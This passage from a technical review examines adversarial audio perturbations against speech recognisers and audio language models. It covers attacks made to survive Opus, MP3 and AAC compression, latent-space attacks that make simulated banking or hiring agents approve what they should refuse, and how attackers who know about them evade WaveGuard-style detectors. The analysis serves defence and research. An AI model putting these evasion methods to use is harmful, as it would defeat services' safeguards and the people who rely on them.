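| Input | Real output | Smoothed output | True slope | Straight-through slope | Smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 2.49 |

The smoothed gradient is small in the middle of an entry's region and large near the boundary at 0.5, so the search concentrates on places where a small change can alter the stored entry. In a codebook of longer frames, the smoothed gradient also reflects which entry the codec would switch to and how that would change the decoded sound, neither of which the straight-through estimate captures.

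Prescott and colleagues first measured how much each attack raised the quantity it was trying to increase. The straight-through attack raised it only modestly, even with larger bounds, while the smoothed attack raised it much more with both recognisers. This measurement shows more directly than a count of wrong words whether the search is working.

The smoothed attack also caused many more errors at shallow and intermediate depths, as the revision's plots show for a bound of 0.005. At that bound, the straight-through attack had left Whisper with an error rate of about 7% behind each neural codec. Under the smoothed attack, the advantage of using four to eight codebooks largely disappeared. The error rate often fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks grew, although DAC with Whisper was an exception.

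Frame B in the example would suggest this reversal. A shallow codec has few boundaries but large jumps between entries, so an attacker who can aim for a boundary gains a lot by crossing it. More codebooks make the jumps smaller and also preserve the speech better. This probably explains why a shallow codec protected well against chance crossings but less well against deliberate ones, though Prescott and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

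### One set of codecs, two conclusions

Both versions report the same error rates for the straight-through attack at a bound of 0.02, but they interpret them differently. The first version presents them as evidence that neural codecs withstand an adaptive attacker. The revision attributes them to poor optimisation and treats them as the outcome of one attack, not as an estimate of robustness. It also concludes that the best intermediate depth is "not an intrinsic property of RVQ" (residual vector quantisation).

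An operator who had read only the first version might have installed DAC with six codebooks and expected Whisper to have an error rate of about 16% under a strong attack. The smoothed attack later defeated the same codec much more often. The first version did include an adaptive attack, so testing a defence against one is not enough. The adaptive attack also has to do at least as well as one designed without knowledge of the defence, and its search has to make progress.

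The revision does not show that neural codecs are worse than MP3 or Opus, because the three kinds of codec were not tested against equally suitable attacks. The smoothed attack needs a codebook to smooth, so it has no direct equivalent for MP3. Its results are also a lower limit on the damage, since a closer approximation to the quantiser might do more.

### How far the results reach

Prescott and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks and left targeted ones to future work. A codec that leaves many wrong words in the output may still stop an attacker from obtaining one exact command. Sadasivan and colleagues tested a targeted attack, but it was designed without accounting for the codec. So neither experiment measures how well a neural codec stops a targeted attacker who has a good gradient through it.

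Both recognisers were also base versions, and larger models might tolerate either the codec or the perturbation better. The speech came from LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, and results would probably be worse on recordings from kitchens, cars and call centres. *Probing the Robustness Properties of Neural Speech Codecs* (2025) tested several neural codecs on speech with background sound, white noise and echo, and found large differences between them. Codecs performed poorly on noisy speech at low bitrates, and the best codecs at high bitrates were not necessarily the best at low ones. Using fewer codebooks to filter out perturbations lowers the bitrate and so increases the risk to noisy speech, and an operator cannot judge that risk from the codec's performance at a higher bitrate.

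## Perturbations built in a neural codec's own representation

An attacker can also use a neural codec to make the perturbation. In CodecAttack, Roh and colleagues encode the carrier with EnCodec, alter the latent and decode it into an ordinary sound file, which then passes through Opus, MP3 or AAC on its way to the target model. They expect the perturbation to survive because EnCodec's decoder has learned to produce the kinds of sound that codecs preserve.

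The attack usually kept most of its success rate after Opus or MP3 compression at 64 kbps and above. It is much less certain that it survived because the perturbation was built in the neural codec's latent space.

### Searching the latent

Let Enc and Dec be EnCodec's encoder and decoder, and let C_b stand for compressing and decoding a clip with Opus at bitrate b. The attacker looks for a change δ to the latent that solves

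minimise the average over b of L(C_b(Dec(Enc(x) + δ))), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i in the latent.

As before, x is the carrier and L is small when the model's output is close to the target text. The decoder is a neural network, so ordinary gradients pass through it, and the straight-through estimate approximates the gradient through Opus. The bound now limits the change in the latent, so it no longer directly limits how loud the perturbation can be.

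EnCodec's latent has 128 numbers per frame and 75 frames per second, or 9,600 numbers for each second of sound, compared with 24,000 samples. Changing one latent number alters a whole stretch of the waveform. The search skips EnCodec's codebooks, so even small changes reach the decoder without rounding.

The target model receives a normal recording, and EnCodec plays no part in delivering it. The argument that the perturbation survives therefore works only if EnCodec's decoder is limited to certain kinds of sound and Opus, MP3 and AAC preserve those kinds particularly well. Roh and colleagues also write that the perturbation survives neural codecs, but they sent no clips through one. Because the search skips the codebooks, EnCodec itself might round the perturbation away. The experiment therefore does not show whether CodecAttack would get past the EnCodec filter that stopped Sadasivan and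 colleagues' attack at 12 kbps and below.

### Three models and three simulated services

The attacker had white-box access to three open audio language models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. Roh and colleagues had the models imitate three kinds of service. The first was a banking agent that heard routine customer requests in English, and the attacker tried to make it confirm something it should refuse. The second was an interview screener that heard weak candidates in English or Mandarin, and the attacker tried to make it recommend hiring them. The third checked music for either signs of AI generation or copyright matches, and the attacker tried to make it clear the track.

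The table gives success rates for two of these tasks at the main perturbation bound, based on 50 attempts per model on banking speech and 45 on the copyright check.

| Carrier and model | Uncompressed | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 32 kbps | Opus, 64 kbps | MP3, 64 kbps | AAC, 64 kbps | AAC, 128 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, Qwen2-Audio | 88% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 74% | 2% | 2% |
| Speech, Qwen2.5-Omni | 82% | 36% | 62% | 76% | 80% | 54% | 66% |
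| Speech, Audio Flamingo 3 | 44% | 2% | 14% | 40% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Music, Qwen2-Audio | 100% | 53% | 93% | 98% | 96% | 73% | 89% |
| Music, Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 29% | 64% | 93% | 84% | 56% | 84% |
| Music, Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 20% | 89% | 96% | 87% | 53% | 78% |

The search included Opus at bitrates from 16 to 128 kbps but never MP3 or AAC, so success through MP3 and AAC is evidence that the perturbation does not depend on the details of one encoder. On these two tasks, the success rate against both Qwen models was the same after MP3 compression at 128 kbps as without compression.

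Most of these settings compress the sound only lightly. The clips are mono with 24,000 samples a second, so if the encoder keeps that sampling rate, MP3 at 64 kbps uses 2.7 bits per sample. That is twice the density at which Brandenburg found MP3's best balance of quality and size. Brandenburg's density corresponds to 32 kbps for these clips. At that bitrate, the attack on Qwen2-Audio with banking speech succeeded only 8% of the time, and at 24 and 16 kbps it never succeeded. Opus at 64 kbps also compresses speech only mildly. An attack over a call at 16 to 32 kbps would have to survive bitrates at which success fell steeply.

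The length of the target text also matters. In a small test on Qwen2-Audio with three music clips per length, targets of up to eight words always worked after Opus, targets of 15 to 20 words worked less reliably, and the attack failed at 32 words. This is expected, since each extra word adds decisions that must all survive the same rounding noise. Target length may also partly explain why music did better than speech in the table, since the music verdicts were single short clauses, while the banking targets included numbers and whole policy statements.

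In the music tasks, a model might also clear an ordinary track without any attack. The results at the smallest perturbation bound largely rule this out. Of the 45 copyright clips, 76% made Qwen2.5-Omni produce the target text when uncompressed, but none did after Opus at 16 kbps, so the model evidently did not produce that wording without a working attack.

### Did the waveform attack fail because of the codec?

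As a control, Roh and colleagues searched for ordinary waveform perturbations against Qwen2-Audio, using banking speech. They kept the loss, the range of Opus bitrates and the number of steps the same, and chose the perturbation bound so that both attacks had an SNR of about 5.8 decibels. The table adds a calculation of the share of its best success rate that each attack kept.

| Opus bitrate | Latent attack | Share of its best rate | Waveform attack | Share of its best rate |
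|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kbps | 10% | 11% | 2% | 8% |
| 24 kbps | 44% | 50% | 18% | 69% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 57% | 16% | 62% |
| 64 kbps | 80% | 91% | 24% | 92% |
| 96 kbps | 86% | 98% | 22% | 85% |
| 128 kbps | 88% | 100% | 26% | 100% |
| 192 kbps | 88% | 100% | 26% | 100% |

At 128 kbps, 44 of 50 latent attacks worked but only 13 waveform attacks did, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Since everything else in the comparison was the same, Roh and colleagues conclude that the latent makes the perturbation robust to codecs.

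However, the waveform attack's success rate stayed between 22% and 26% from 64 kbps upwards. If compression were limiting the attack, the rate should have risen with the bitrate, because Opus changes a mono voice very little at 128 or 192 kbps. The latent attack reached its uncompressed rate of 88% at 128 kbps, so the waveform attack had presumably levelled off at its own uncompressed rate too. Roh and colleagues do not report that rate, but if it is near 26%, about three-quarters of the waveform attacks fail even without compression.

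The two attacks lost similar shares of their best success rates to Opus. The waveform attack kept a slightly larger share at 24 and 32 kbps, and through MP3 at 32 kbps it succeeded on five clips, compared with four for the latent attack. This comparison somewhat favours the waveform attack, because its 13 successes probably came from the easiest clips and targets, which would also have the largest margins. With so few clips, differences of a few points are not meaningful. There is little evidence here that latent perturbations, once they work, survive compression better than waveform ones.

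There are other reasons to suspect that the waveform search was weak. A perturbation at 5.8 decibels is very loud for an attack that mostly fails. Sadasivan and colleagues had computed waveforms that made the same model produce a chosen phrase every time, although their task was easier in one respect because the attack didn't have to compete with speech. Carlini and Wagner had also made targeted waveform perturbations that survived MP3. The straight-through estimate may have sent the waveform search in the wrong direction more often than the latent search, since gradient errors at individual samples matter more when the search controls each sample directly.

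The latent may simply make the search easier, because it has fewer numbers to adjust and each one produces a coherent change over many samples instead of a click in one. An attacker would then get more working clips at the same SNR, with or without compression. This would not support the claim that codecs preserve latent perturbations while discarding others.

Reporting the waveform attack's success rate without compression would largely settle whether the codec caused it to fail. A second control would restrict the waveform perturbation to frequencies below 4 kHz and keep everything else the same. Comparing its success rate with the latent attack's would then show whether the frequency range explains the gap.

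### Where the perturbations put their energy

Roh and colleagues base their explanation on frequency. In the latent attack, 88.4% of the perturbation's energy was below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% in the waveform attack. Codecs spend most of their bits on low frequencies, so the latent perturbation should lose less in compression.

However, the cosine similarities given earlier for Opus at 16 kbps, about 0.76 below 400 Hz and 0.3 above 4 kHz, were about the same for both attacks. Opus therefore preserves a latent perturbation no better than a waveform perturbation at the same frequencies. This rules out the idea that sounds from a neural decoder have some special quality that other codecs preserve, so any advantage in survival has to come from how the perturbation's energy is distributed across frequencies.

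The difference in energy looks too small to explain the difference in success. Suppose a codec removed everything above 4 kHz and nothing below it. The latent perturbation would lose 11.6% of its energy, or 0.5 decibels, and the waveform perturbation would lose 29.9%, or 1.5 decibels. An attacker could offset the one-decibel difference by increasing the waveform perturbation's amplitude by about 12%. At 64 kbps and above, where the gap in success was widest, Opus does not remove these frequencies.

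This calculation treats all energy as equally useful, which it may not be. A waveform attack could depend heavily on a faint high-frequency part, as attacks on one sound-event classifier evidently did in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment. The division at 4 kHz also hides differences at lower frequencies. When Roh and colleagues divided the spectrum into Bark bands, which approximate the ear's critical bands, the energies of the two perturbations had almost no rank correlation (0.017). About a third of the latent perturbation's energy was below 400 Hz, where Opus was most accurate. Differences in frequency could therefore explain part of the loss at 16 kbps, but not why about three-quarters of the waveform attacks still failed at 192 kbps.

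### What the decoder can produce

Roh and colleagues examined the decoder's Jacobian (the derivatives that give the effect of each latent number on each output sample) to find out why latent perturbations favour low frequencies. They changed each number in a three-frame latent separately and measured the energy of the resulting sound in each Bark band. For all 128 positions in a frame, the energy peaked between about 1.8 and 2.5 kHz, with little above 4 kHz.

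They then compared three kinds of perturbation of equal size. The energy profile calculated from the derivatives and the profile of random changes to the latent were almost identical, with 92% to 93% of the energy below 4 kHz. Random changes have no target, so the concentration at low frequencies must come from the decoder. The adversarial perturbation differed mainly below 400 Hz, where it had 42% of its energy, twice the share of the other two. (The lower figure of about a third comes from the comparison with the waveform attack.) The search had apparently moved energy into the range that Opus preserves best.

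The comparison with random changes is a good control, and it supports the claim that EnCodec's decoder favours low frequencies. Roh and colleagues' stronger claim, that latent perturbations are structurally confined below 4 kHz because the decoder can't produce higher frequencies, can't be right as stated. EnCodec works at 24,000 samples a second and has to reproduce the hiss of an "s" and the ring of a cymbal, both of which have much of their energy above 4 kHz. Between 11% and 12% of the adversarial perturbation's own energy was also above 4 kHz.

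A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one latent. Because the decoder is nonlinear, its response around a vowel can differ from its response around a consonant, and a large change can have effects that the derivatives do not predict. The analysis shows a strong tendency for the latents tested, but it does not set a limit on what the decoder can produce, and an attacker may be able to exploit or overcome that tendency.

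### The supposed 4 kHz cutoff in Opus

In comparing the two spectra, Roh and colleagues mark a narrowband cutoff at about 4 kHz for Opus at 16 kbps. Opus has a narrowband mode that ends at 4 kHz, but an encoder would not normally use it at that bitrate. Valin and colleagues recommend 16 kbps for wideband speech, which extends to 8 kHz.

The encoder's actual behaviour is even further from the supposed cutoff. *Opus Recommended Settings* gives rough thresholds of 10 kbps for wideband mono speech and 16 kbps for fullband. The release notes for version 1.2 of the encoder library, libopus, list fullband speech from 14 kbps among the changes (Opus, 2017). A current encoder at 16 kbps is therefore likely to keep sound well above 4 kHz and code it coarsely, unless an application forces narrowband mode.

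The survival measurements also suggest that Opus coded the band above 4 kHz coarsely rather than removing it. Coarse coding would produce a cosine similarity of 0.3, but removal could not, because nothing of either perturbation would have remained in that band.

The mistake does not affect the success rates, which come from running the real encoder. But it weakens the explanation of why waveform perturbations fail, because the encoder coarsely rounds most of their high-frequency energy instead of filtering it out, and part of that energy can survive the rounding.

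### What including Opus in the search contributes

Roh and colleagues repeated the latent attack without Opus in the search, so it minimised the loss only for the uncompressed clip. They used Qwen2-Audio and the 40 music clips for the AI check.

| Search | Uncompressed | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 24 kbps | Opus, 32 kbps | AAC, 64 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Opus at random bitrates | 97.5% | 17.5% | 40% | 60% | 47.5% |
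| Without Opus | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Including Opus in the search made the attack succeed on one fewer clip out of 40 without compression, but made it possible at low bitrates. It also tripled the success rate through AAC, which the search never used. The perturbation presumably gained a larger margin or moved to frequencies that most codecs preserve.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness comes from the latent rather than the search procedure. The perturbations found without Opus in the search came from the same decoder and had the same bound, yet none survived compression at 32 kbps. If the decoder could produce only sounds that codecs keep, some should have survived. Roh and colleagues say these perturbations failed because a search without the codec spreads energy across the full spectrum, including the high frequencies that Opus discards. But they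 also conclude from their analysis of the decoder that latent perturbations cannot reach those frequencies.

The experiment also removes Opus from the search entirely, so it can't separate the benefit of searching through Opus from the benefit of averaging over several bitrates. That would require a comparison with a search through Opus at a single low bitrate. An attacker who knows a call's bitrate might do better with that search than with the average, and one who guesses the bitrate wrong might do worse.

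### Why AAC stopped the attack on speech

With banking speech, AAC reduced the attack success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 88% to 2% and on Audio Flamingo 3 from 44% to 0%. It affected Qwen2.5-Omni much less. With music, between 60% and 89% of attacks on the three models still worked at 96 kbps and above.

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to masking. Music has strong bass, which raises the masking threshold below 400 Hz, and they write that AAC "preserves whatever sits under the masker". This reverses the threshold's role in the encoder, because a higher threshold permits coarser rounding, which should make a perturbation less likely to survive. Strong bass could instead help by giving the carrier large coefficients that act as dither for the perturbation.

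Neither account fits the finding that bitrate had no effect. Between 64 and 192 kbps, the encoder's budget triples from 2.7 to 8 bits per sample, so rounding should become much finer. Yet the success rate on Qwen2-Audio with banking speech was 2% at all four bitrates tested. Roh and colleagues also measured how far AAC moved the model's internal features relative to the attack. For both models and both kinds of carrier, the result was identical to three decimal places at 96, 128 and 192 kbps. The encoder probably produced almost the same sound at all three settings, as it would if it had already met its noise targets and did not need more bits.

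A drop in attack success that persists at higher bitrates suggests a cause that does not depend on bitrate. AAC encoding adds a delay, which only some software trims, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that shifting a clip in time could defeat perturbations that were not designed to withstand it. The encoder may also have filtered out the highest frequencies or replaced noise-like bands with synthetic noise. Any of these could weaken the speech attacks more than the music attacks, which had louder perturbations and shorter targets and so could probably tolerate more distortion. None of these explanations is established, but applying the same delay or filter to uncompressed clips would show whether it alone stops the attack.

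Results also varied within speech, so the division between speech and music is less clear than it looks. For interviews in English, AAC at 96 kbps and above cut the success rate on Qwen2-Audio from 92% to 8%. For interviews in Mandarin, the rate fell only from 29% to 21%, or from seven clips to five out of 24. The numbers are small, but the absence of musical bass does not explain why the two languages differ.

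Roh and colleagues also draw conclusions about the internal features of more models than they analyzed. They write that the failures on both Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 exceed a certain threshold of feature movement, but they did not measure this movement in Audio Flamingo 3 because its software was incompatible.

The 2% figure therefore does not show that AAC protects speech services. The protection nearly disappeared when the target was Qwen2.5-Omni. With the largest perturbation bound, 86% of attacks on that model with banking speech still worked after AAC at 96 kbps and above. The search also did not account for AAC, so the result applies to an attacker who had planned for a different codec.

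### The same attack with Mimi and DAC

Roh and colleagues repeated the method with Mimi and DAC to see whether it depends on EnCodec. They used 19 of the copyright-check clips and Qwen2.5-Omni. The SNR in the table compares the altered clip with the same codec's decoding of the unaltered latent, so it excludes the codec's own errors. The other columns count successful clips out of 19.

| Codec used to make the perturbation | SNR of the perturbation | Uncompressed | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 24 kbps | Opus, 32 kbps | Opus, 64 kbps | AAC, 64 kbps |
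|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | −1.1 dB | 19 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 18 | 13 |
| Mimi | −6.1 dB | 7 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| DAC | 13.7 dB | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Roh and colleagues take this to confirm that surviving compression is a general property of neural codecs' latents. All three versions survived Opus at 64 kbps with little loss, but at lower bitrates, louder perturbations survived better. At 24 kbps, Mimi's very loud perturbations lost none of their successes, EnCodec's lost eight of 19, and DAC's, by far the quietest, lost five of seven. Loud waveform perturbations would also be expected to survive better than quiet ones.

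With so few clips, the order could also reflect other differences between the codecs. Mimi and DAC each produced only seven working attacks, and Mimi's count rose to nine after its clips went through Opus at 32 kbps, which shows how much the counts can vary. Mimi's output also averaged about 15 decibels quieter than the original music, because the attack bypassed part of the codec that normally handles the latent. The spectral analysis covered only EnCodec, so it is not known whether perturbations from the other two decoders also favour low frequencies.

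### The cost in sound quality

The perturbation bound controls how audible the attack is and how well it survives. In the next table, the sound-quality figures for banking speech are averages over clips made for all three models, but the success rates are for Qwen2-Audio only.

| Perturbation bound | SNR | PESQ | STOI | Uncompressed | Opus, 16 kbps | Opus, 32 kbps | Opus, 64 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
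| Smallest | 8.5 dB | 2.6 | 0.96 | 58% | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| Main | 6.1 dB | 1.7 | 0.90 | 88% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Largest | 3.7 dB | 1.3 | 0.85 | 92% | 36% | 72% | 92% |

Even the smallest bound allowed a perturbation with 14% of the speech's power, and the largest allowed 42%. At the main bound, the speech was still intelligible, but its PESQ score of 1.7 is close to the bottom of the scale, and a listener would probably take the clip for a bad recording. It might not arouse suspicion on a poor telephone line, but the perturbation is much more audible than the nearly inaudible ones of Qin and colleagues.

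Success at low bitrates depended strongly on this extra loudness. At 32 kbps, the attack kept 38% of its uncompressed success rate with the smallest bound, 57% with the main one and 78% with the largest.

The perturbations were even louder for music. At the main bound, the average SNR was 3.9 decibels for the AI-check clips and 0 decibels for the copyright clips, meaning the perturbation had as much power as the music. The clips with the loudest perturbations also had the highest success rates in the experiment. PESQ and STOI are designed for speech, so their scores are not very informative for music. Roh and colleagues write that the tracks keep the character of their genre and would not sound obviously corrupted to a casual listener, but they report no listening test.

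They also argue that the low quality is unavoidable, because a perturbation with a PESQ score near 4 would have to lie in frequencies that codecs remove. Their own DAC clips are evidence against this, since they scored 3.2 and six of the seven attacks that had worked uncompressed still worked through Opus at 64 kbps. That score is for music, though, so it is only a rough guide. In Chen and colleagues' tests, perturbations with an SNR of almost 35 decibels fooled a speaker recogniser after MP3 at 24 kbps, but getting a system to name the wrong speaker is much easier than getting it to produce a whole sentence. Quality and survival do conflict at low bitrates, but how much depends on the task.

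### How far the results apply to real services

The attack is white-box and its clips did not transfer between models, so the result is most relevant to services that run an unmodified open model. Roh and colleagues tested no commercial service. Their music tasks are particularly far from practice. They give YouTube's copyright system as an example, but that system compares a recording's fingerprint with a database, and making a language model answer that a track has no match would not change that comparison.

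The tests also simulated the delivery. In the banking scenario, the attacker telephones the agent, but the tests did not include G.711 or the mobile telephone codecs. G.711 removes everything above 4 kHz but does not round as coarsely as Opus does at low bitrates, so a low-frequency perturbation might survive it well. Each test compressed the clip once at one bitrate. Spittka and colleagues note that in a real call the Opus bitrate can change at any moment, and that when a packet is lost, the decoder may have to reconstruct the missing sound from the next packet or conceal the gap. A search that averages over bitrates should cope with bitrate changes, but it does not prepare the perturbation for missing frames.

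The sample sizes are modest, and one is reported inconsistently. The main text gives 50 carriers for the banking task, while the appendix describes 25 speech clips with 50 target texts. If each clip was used twice, the 50 attempts were not fully independent. That would make the percentages less precise but would not cast doubt on a difference as large as 88% versus 26%.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment since it was published in May 2026, and nobody seems to have published a test of its explanation. The success rates still show that Opus and MP3 at ordinary quality settings do not reliably stop a prepared white-box attacker. This holds whether the attack succeeds mainly because of the latent, the loudness or the use of Opus in the search.

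### A network that generates latent perturbations

CodecAttack takes about eight minutes per clip on one data-centre graphics card because it runs a new search for each recording. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) avoid this search in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* by training a neural network to produce the perturbation. The network takes a clip's DAC latent and the desired result, such as a class of sound or another person's voice, and returns a change to the latent. DAC's decoder then turns the altered latent into sound. Training requires white-box access to the target model, but afterwards each clip takes less than seven milliseconds, which would be fast enough for live audio.

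The targets were classifiers and a speaker-verification system, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Targeted attacks succeeded on 78% of one-second spoken commands, 97% of environmental sounds, 94% of urban scenes and 99.8% of the speaker-verification trials. Making a classifier output a particular label out of a few dozen is much easier than making a language model write a particular sentence, so these rates are not comparable with those of Roh and colleagues.

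The comparison with other generators does not show that the latent is essential. Two earlier networks that produce waveform perturbations directly did better on targeted attacks against spoken commands, at 94% and 81%, and slightly better on urban scenes. The latent method did better on environmental sounds and speaker verification. Bhattacharya and colleagues call their perturbations stealthy, but they report no listening test or measure of sound quality.

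They did not test compression either. They trained their generator without a codec such as Opus, and the closest evidence suggests that this could matter. In the experiment by Roh and colleagues, latent perturbations made without Opus all failed at 32 kbps, and only two of 19 DAC clips worked at that bitrate even when the search included Opus. Classification attacks may have more margin, so the generated perturbations could still survive a call. Compressing the existing clips and running them through the same classifiers again would test this.

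## Detecting attacks by comparing outputs before and after compression

Comparing transcripts before and after compression can reveal an attack even when compression doesn't restore the correct transcript. After MP3 compression, none of Das and colleagues' attacked clips produced its target phrase, but the new transcripts were still mostly wrong. MP3 worked poorly as a filter, but the change in transcript may be enough to detect the attack.

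The operator runs the model on both the received clip and a compressed copy, and raises an alarm if the two outputs differ too much. Users still get the output for the uncompressed clip, so compression harms them only if it causes a false alarm.

### From two transcripts to an alarm

Let T(x) be the model's transcript of a clip x, C the codec, d a measure of the distance between two transcripts, and t a threshold. The operator raises an alarm if

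d(T(x), T(C(x))) > t.

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) counts the characters that must change to turn one transcript into the other and divides by the length of the longer one. This differs slightly from the usual character error rate because neither transcript is known to be correct and the result can't exceed 1.

In the earlier example, where "turn the lights off now" becomes "turn the light off", the distance is 0.22. If an attacker alters the clip so that the recogniser outputs "open the door", and compression restores the speaker's words, the two transcripts are fifteen edits apart, a distance of 0.65. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the second clip but not the first.

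A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Hussain and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated attacked from ordinary clips in a small separate set. These ranged from 0.26 to 0.48, depending on the recogniser and how they processed the copy. Thresholds chosen this way also depend on the attacks in the set.

### Four codecs and a keyword recogniser

Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on a small neural network that recognises single spoken words. They generated the attacks with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidate perturbations without needing gradients. They made 20 altered clips for every pair of a spoken word and a different target word, 1,800 in all, and mixed these with 1,800 ordinary clips. Because the network had so few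 possible outputs, they could flag a clip whenever compression with a single codec changed the recognised word, without measuring a distance or setting a threshold.

In the table, recall is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were set off by attacks. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary clips that set off an alarm. It can be calculated from recall and precision because there were equal numbers of attacks and ordinary clips.

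| Method | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 70.7% | 93.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC | 81.2% | 95.0% | 4.3% |
| Opus | 81.8% | 94.5% | 4.8% |
| Speex | 88.5% | 93.7% | 6.0% |
| Band-pass filter | 40.6% | 97.3% | 1.1% |
| Stereo panning and 1% lengthening | 82.4% | 95.8% | 3.6% |
| At least three of the six | 88.1% | 96.1% | 3.6% |
| At least two of the six | 91.2% | 93.5% | 6.3% |

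Speex caught the most attacks of the four codecs but also raised the most false alarms. Without bitrates, it is impossible to tell how much of its lead comes from heavier compression. Panning the sound and stretching it by 1% did as well as Opus. Voting helped mainly by cutting false alarms. The three-vote rule caught about as many attacks as Speex, with 40% fewer false alarms. More elaborate ways of combining the six methods, such as decision trees, caught at most 94.4% of attacks, with about one false alarm for every eight ordinary clips.

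The errors fit the earlier account of margins and frequencies. Attacks that the two-vote rule missed had raised the clip's average frequency by 988 Hz, against 1,176 Hz for those it caught, so the missed perturbations were probably somewhat lower in the spectrum, where codecs preserve sound more accurately. The recogniser had correctly labelled only 40.4% of the ordinary clips that raised false alarms, compared with 92.7% of the rest. A clip near a decision boundary changes label easily, whether an attack or unclear speech put it there, so false alarms fall mostly on people whose speech the recogniser already handles badly.

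Rajaratnam and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They warn that such an attacker could concentrate the perturbation in speech frequencies, and that adaptive attacks had already beaten similar ensembles for images.

### WaveGuard against unaware attackers

Hussain and colleagues processed the copy in one of five ways, none of which used these codecs. They rounded each sample to six bits, lowered the sampling rate to 6,000 samples a second and raised it again, weakened the lowest and highest frequencies, or rebuilt the speech from a reduced description, either mel features or linear prediction coefficients.

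The attacks included Carlini and Wagner's on DeepSpeech and two by Qin and colleagues on Lingvo, one hidden by masking and one made to survive room echo. A fourth attack used a single perturbation meant to make DeepSpeech mistranscribe any clip it was added to, without aiming for particular words. Each attack had 100 clips.

Hussain and colleagues report the AUC (area under the curve), here the chance that a randomly chosen attacked clip has a larger distance than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the targeted attacks, the AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 in every case except rounding against the echo-resistant attack, where it was 0.93. Making a perturbation resistant to echo evidently did little to make it resistant to the other changes. The untargeted perturbation was harder to detect, with AUCs from 0.91 to 0.97, because its transcripts stayed closer to the original words and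 so differed less in the comparison.

Most of the extra time goes to running the recogniser again. DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds per clip on an ordinary processor, and preparing the copy took at most 0.8 seconds. An operator with spare hardware can run the two transcriptions at the same time.

### WaveGuard against attackers who know about it

To escape detection, the attacker needs the target text from both versions of the clip. Hussain and colleagues therefore minimised the sum of two losses,

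L(x + δ) + L(g(x + δ)),

where g is the detector's processing. They limited the change to any sample, on a scale where full volume is 32,768, and tightened the limit whenever both versions gave the exact target. The table shows the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech, in decibels.

| Processing of the copy | Starting limit | Peak relative to speech | Copies that gave the exact target | AUC |
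|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 500 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | −44.1 dB | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding to six bits | 500 | −36.7 dB | 81% | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | −32.7 dB | 78% | 0.31 |
| Linear prediction | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel features | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0% | 0.97 |
| Linear prediction | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel features | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0% | 0.92 |
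| Linear prediction | 4,000 | −16.7 dB | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel features | 4,000 | −15.1 dB | 31% | 0.48 |

The three simple methods failed. The attacker hardly had to make the perturbation louder to defeat filtering. An AUC well below 0.5 means the two transcripts of an attacked clip matched more closely than those of an ordinary clip, because the search had optimized the perturbation to make them match.

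The two rebuilding methods worked at the lower limits but failed at the highest, where the perturbation was 27 to 30 times as large as without a detector. Its peak was about a sixth of the speech's, which a listener would hear. Hussain and colleagues tested no limit between 1,000 and 4,000, so it is uncertain where each detector fails, and a better search might find quieter perturbations.

Their first attempt on linear prediction shows how much the results depend on the search method. With the straight-through estimate, the detector still caught every attack when the limit was 16,000 and the perturbation was louder than the speech, which is one sign of a masked gradient. When they wrote a version of linear prediction that gradients could pass through, the same detector failed at a peak of −16.7 decibels.

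Making perturbations louder did not by itself help the attacker avoid detection. Hussain and colleagues also scaled up perturbations that had been made to attack DeepSpeech with no detector present, until their peak was only 5.4 decibels below that of the speech. Both rebuilding methods still correctly classified 98% to 99% of clips as attacked or ordinary.

### Why rebuilding speech differs from compressing it

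MP3 stores rounded versions of as many coefficients as the bitrate allows, so a small perturbation can survive on average. Rebuilding the audio starts from a description that omits most of the waveform's detail, and storing that description more precisely does not recover the detail.

For mel features, Hussain and colleagues measured the energy in 80 frequency bands for each short stretch of sound. They discarded the phase, which determines how the waves at different frequencies line up in time, and used an algorithm to estimate a plausible replacement. For linear prediction, they kept 20 filter weights for every 12.5 milliseconds, or 1,600 numbers a second instead of 16,000 samples, and rebuilt the speech by feeding random noise through the filter. The SILK layer of Opus uses the same kind of filter but also sends a rounded excitation signal, which can carry a perturbation. To affect speech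 rebuilt from noise, an attacker has to change the filter itself, which also changes the resonances of the voice.

This explanation is incomplete for mel features. DeepSpeech also uses features based on mel bands and ignores phase, so any perturbation that fools it must already appear in features of this kind. If the rebuilt waveform had the same features, the attack would survive. Hussain and colleagues say that estimating magnitude and phase distorts the sound enough to change the recogniser's features. Some of the protection therefore comes from errors in rebuilding the waveform, and a more accurate method might protect less.

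### Speaker scores before and after a neural codec

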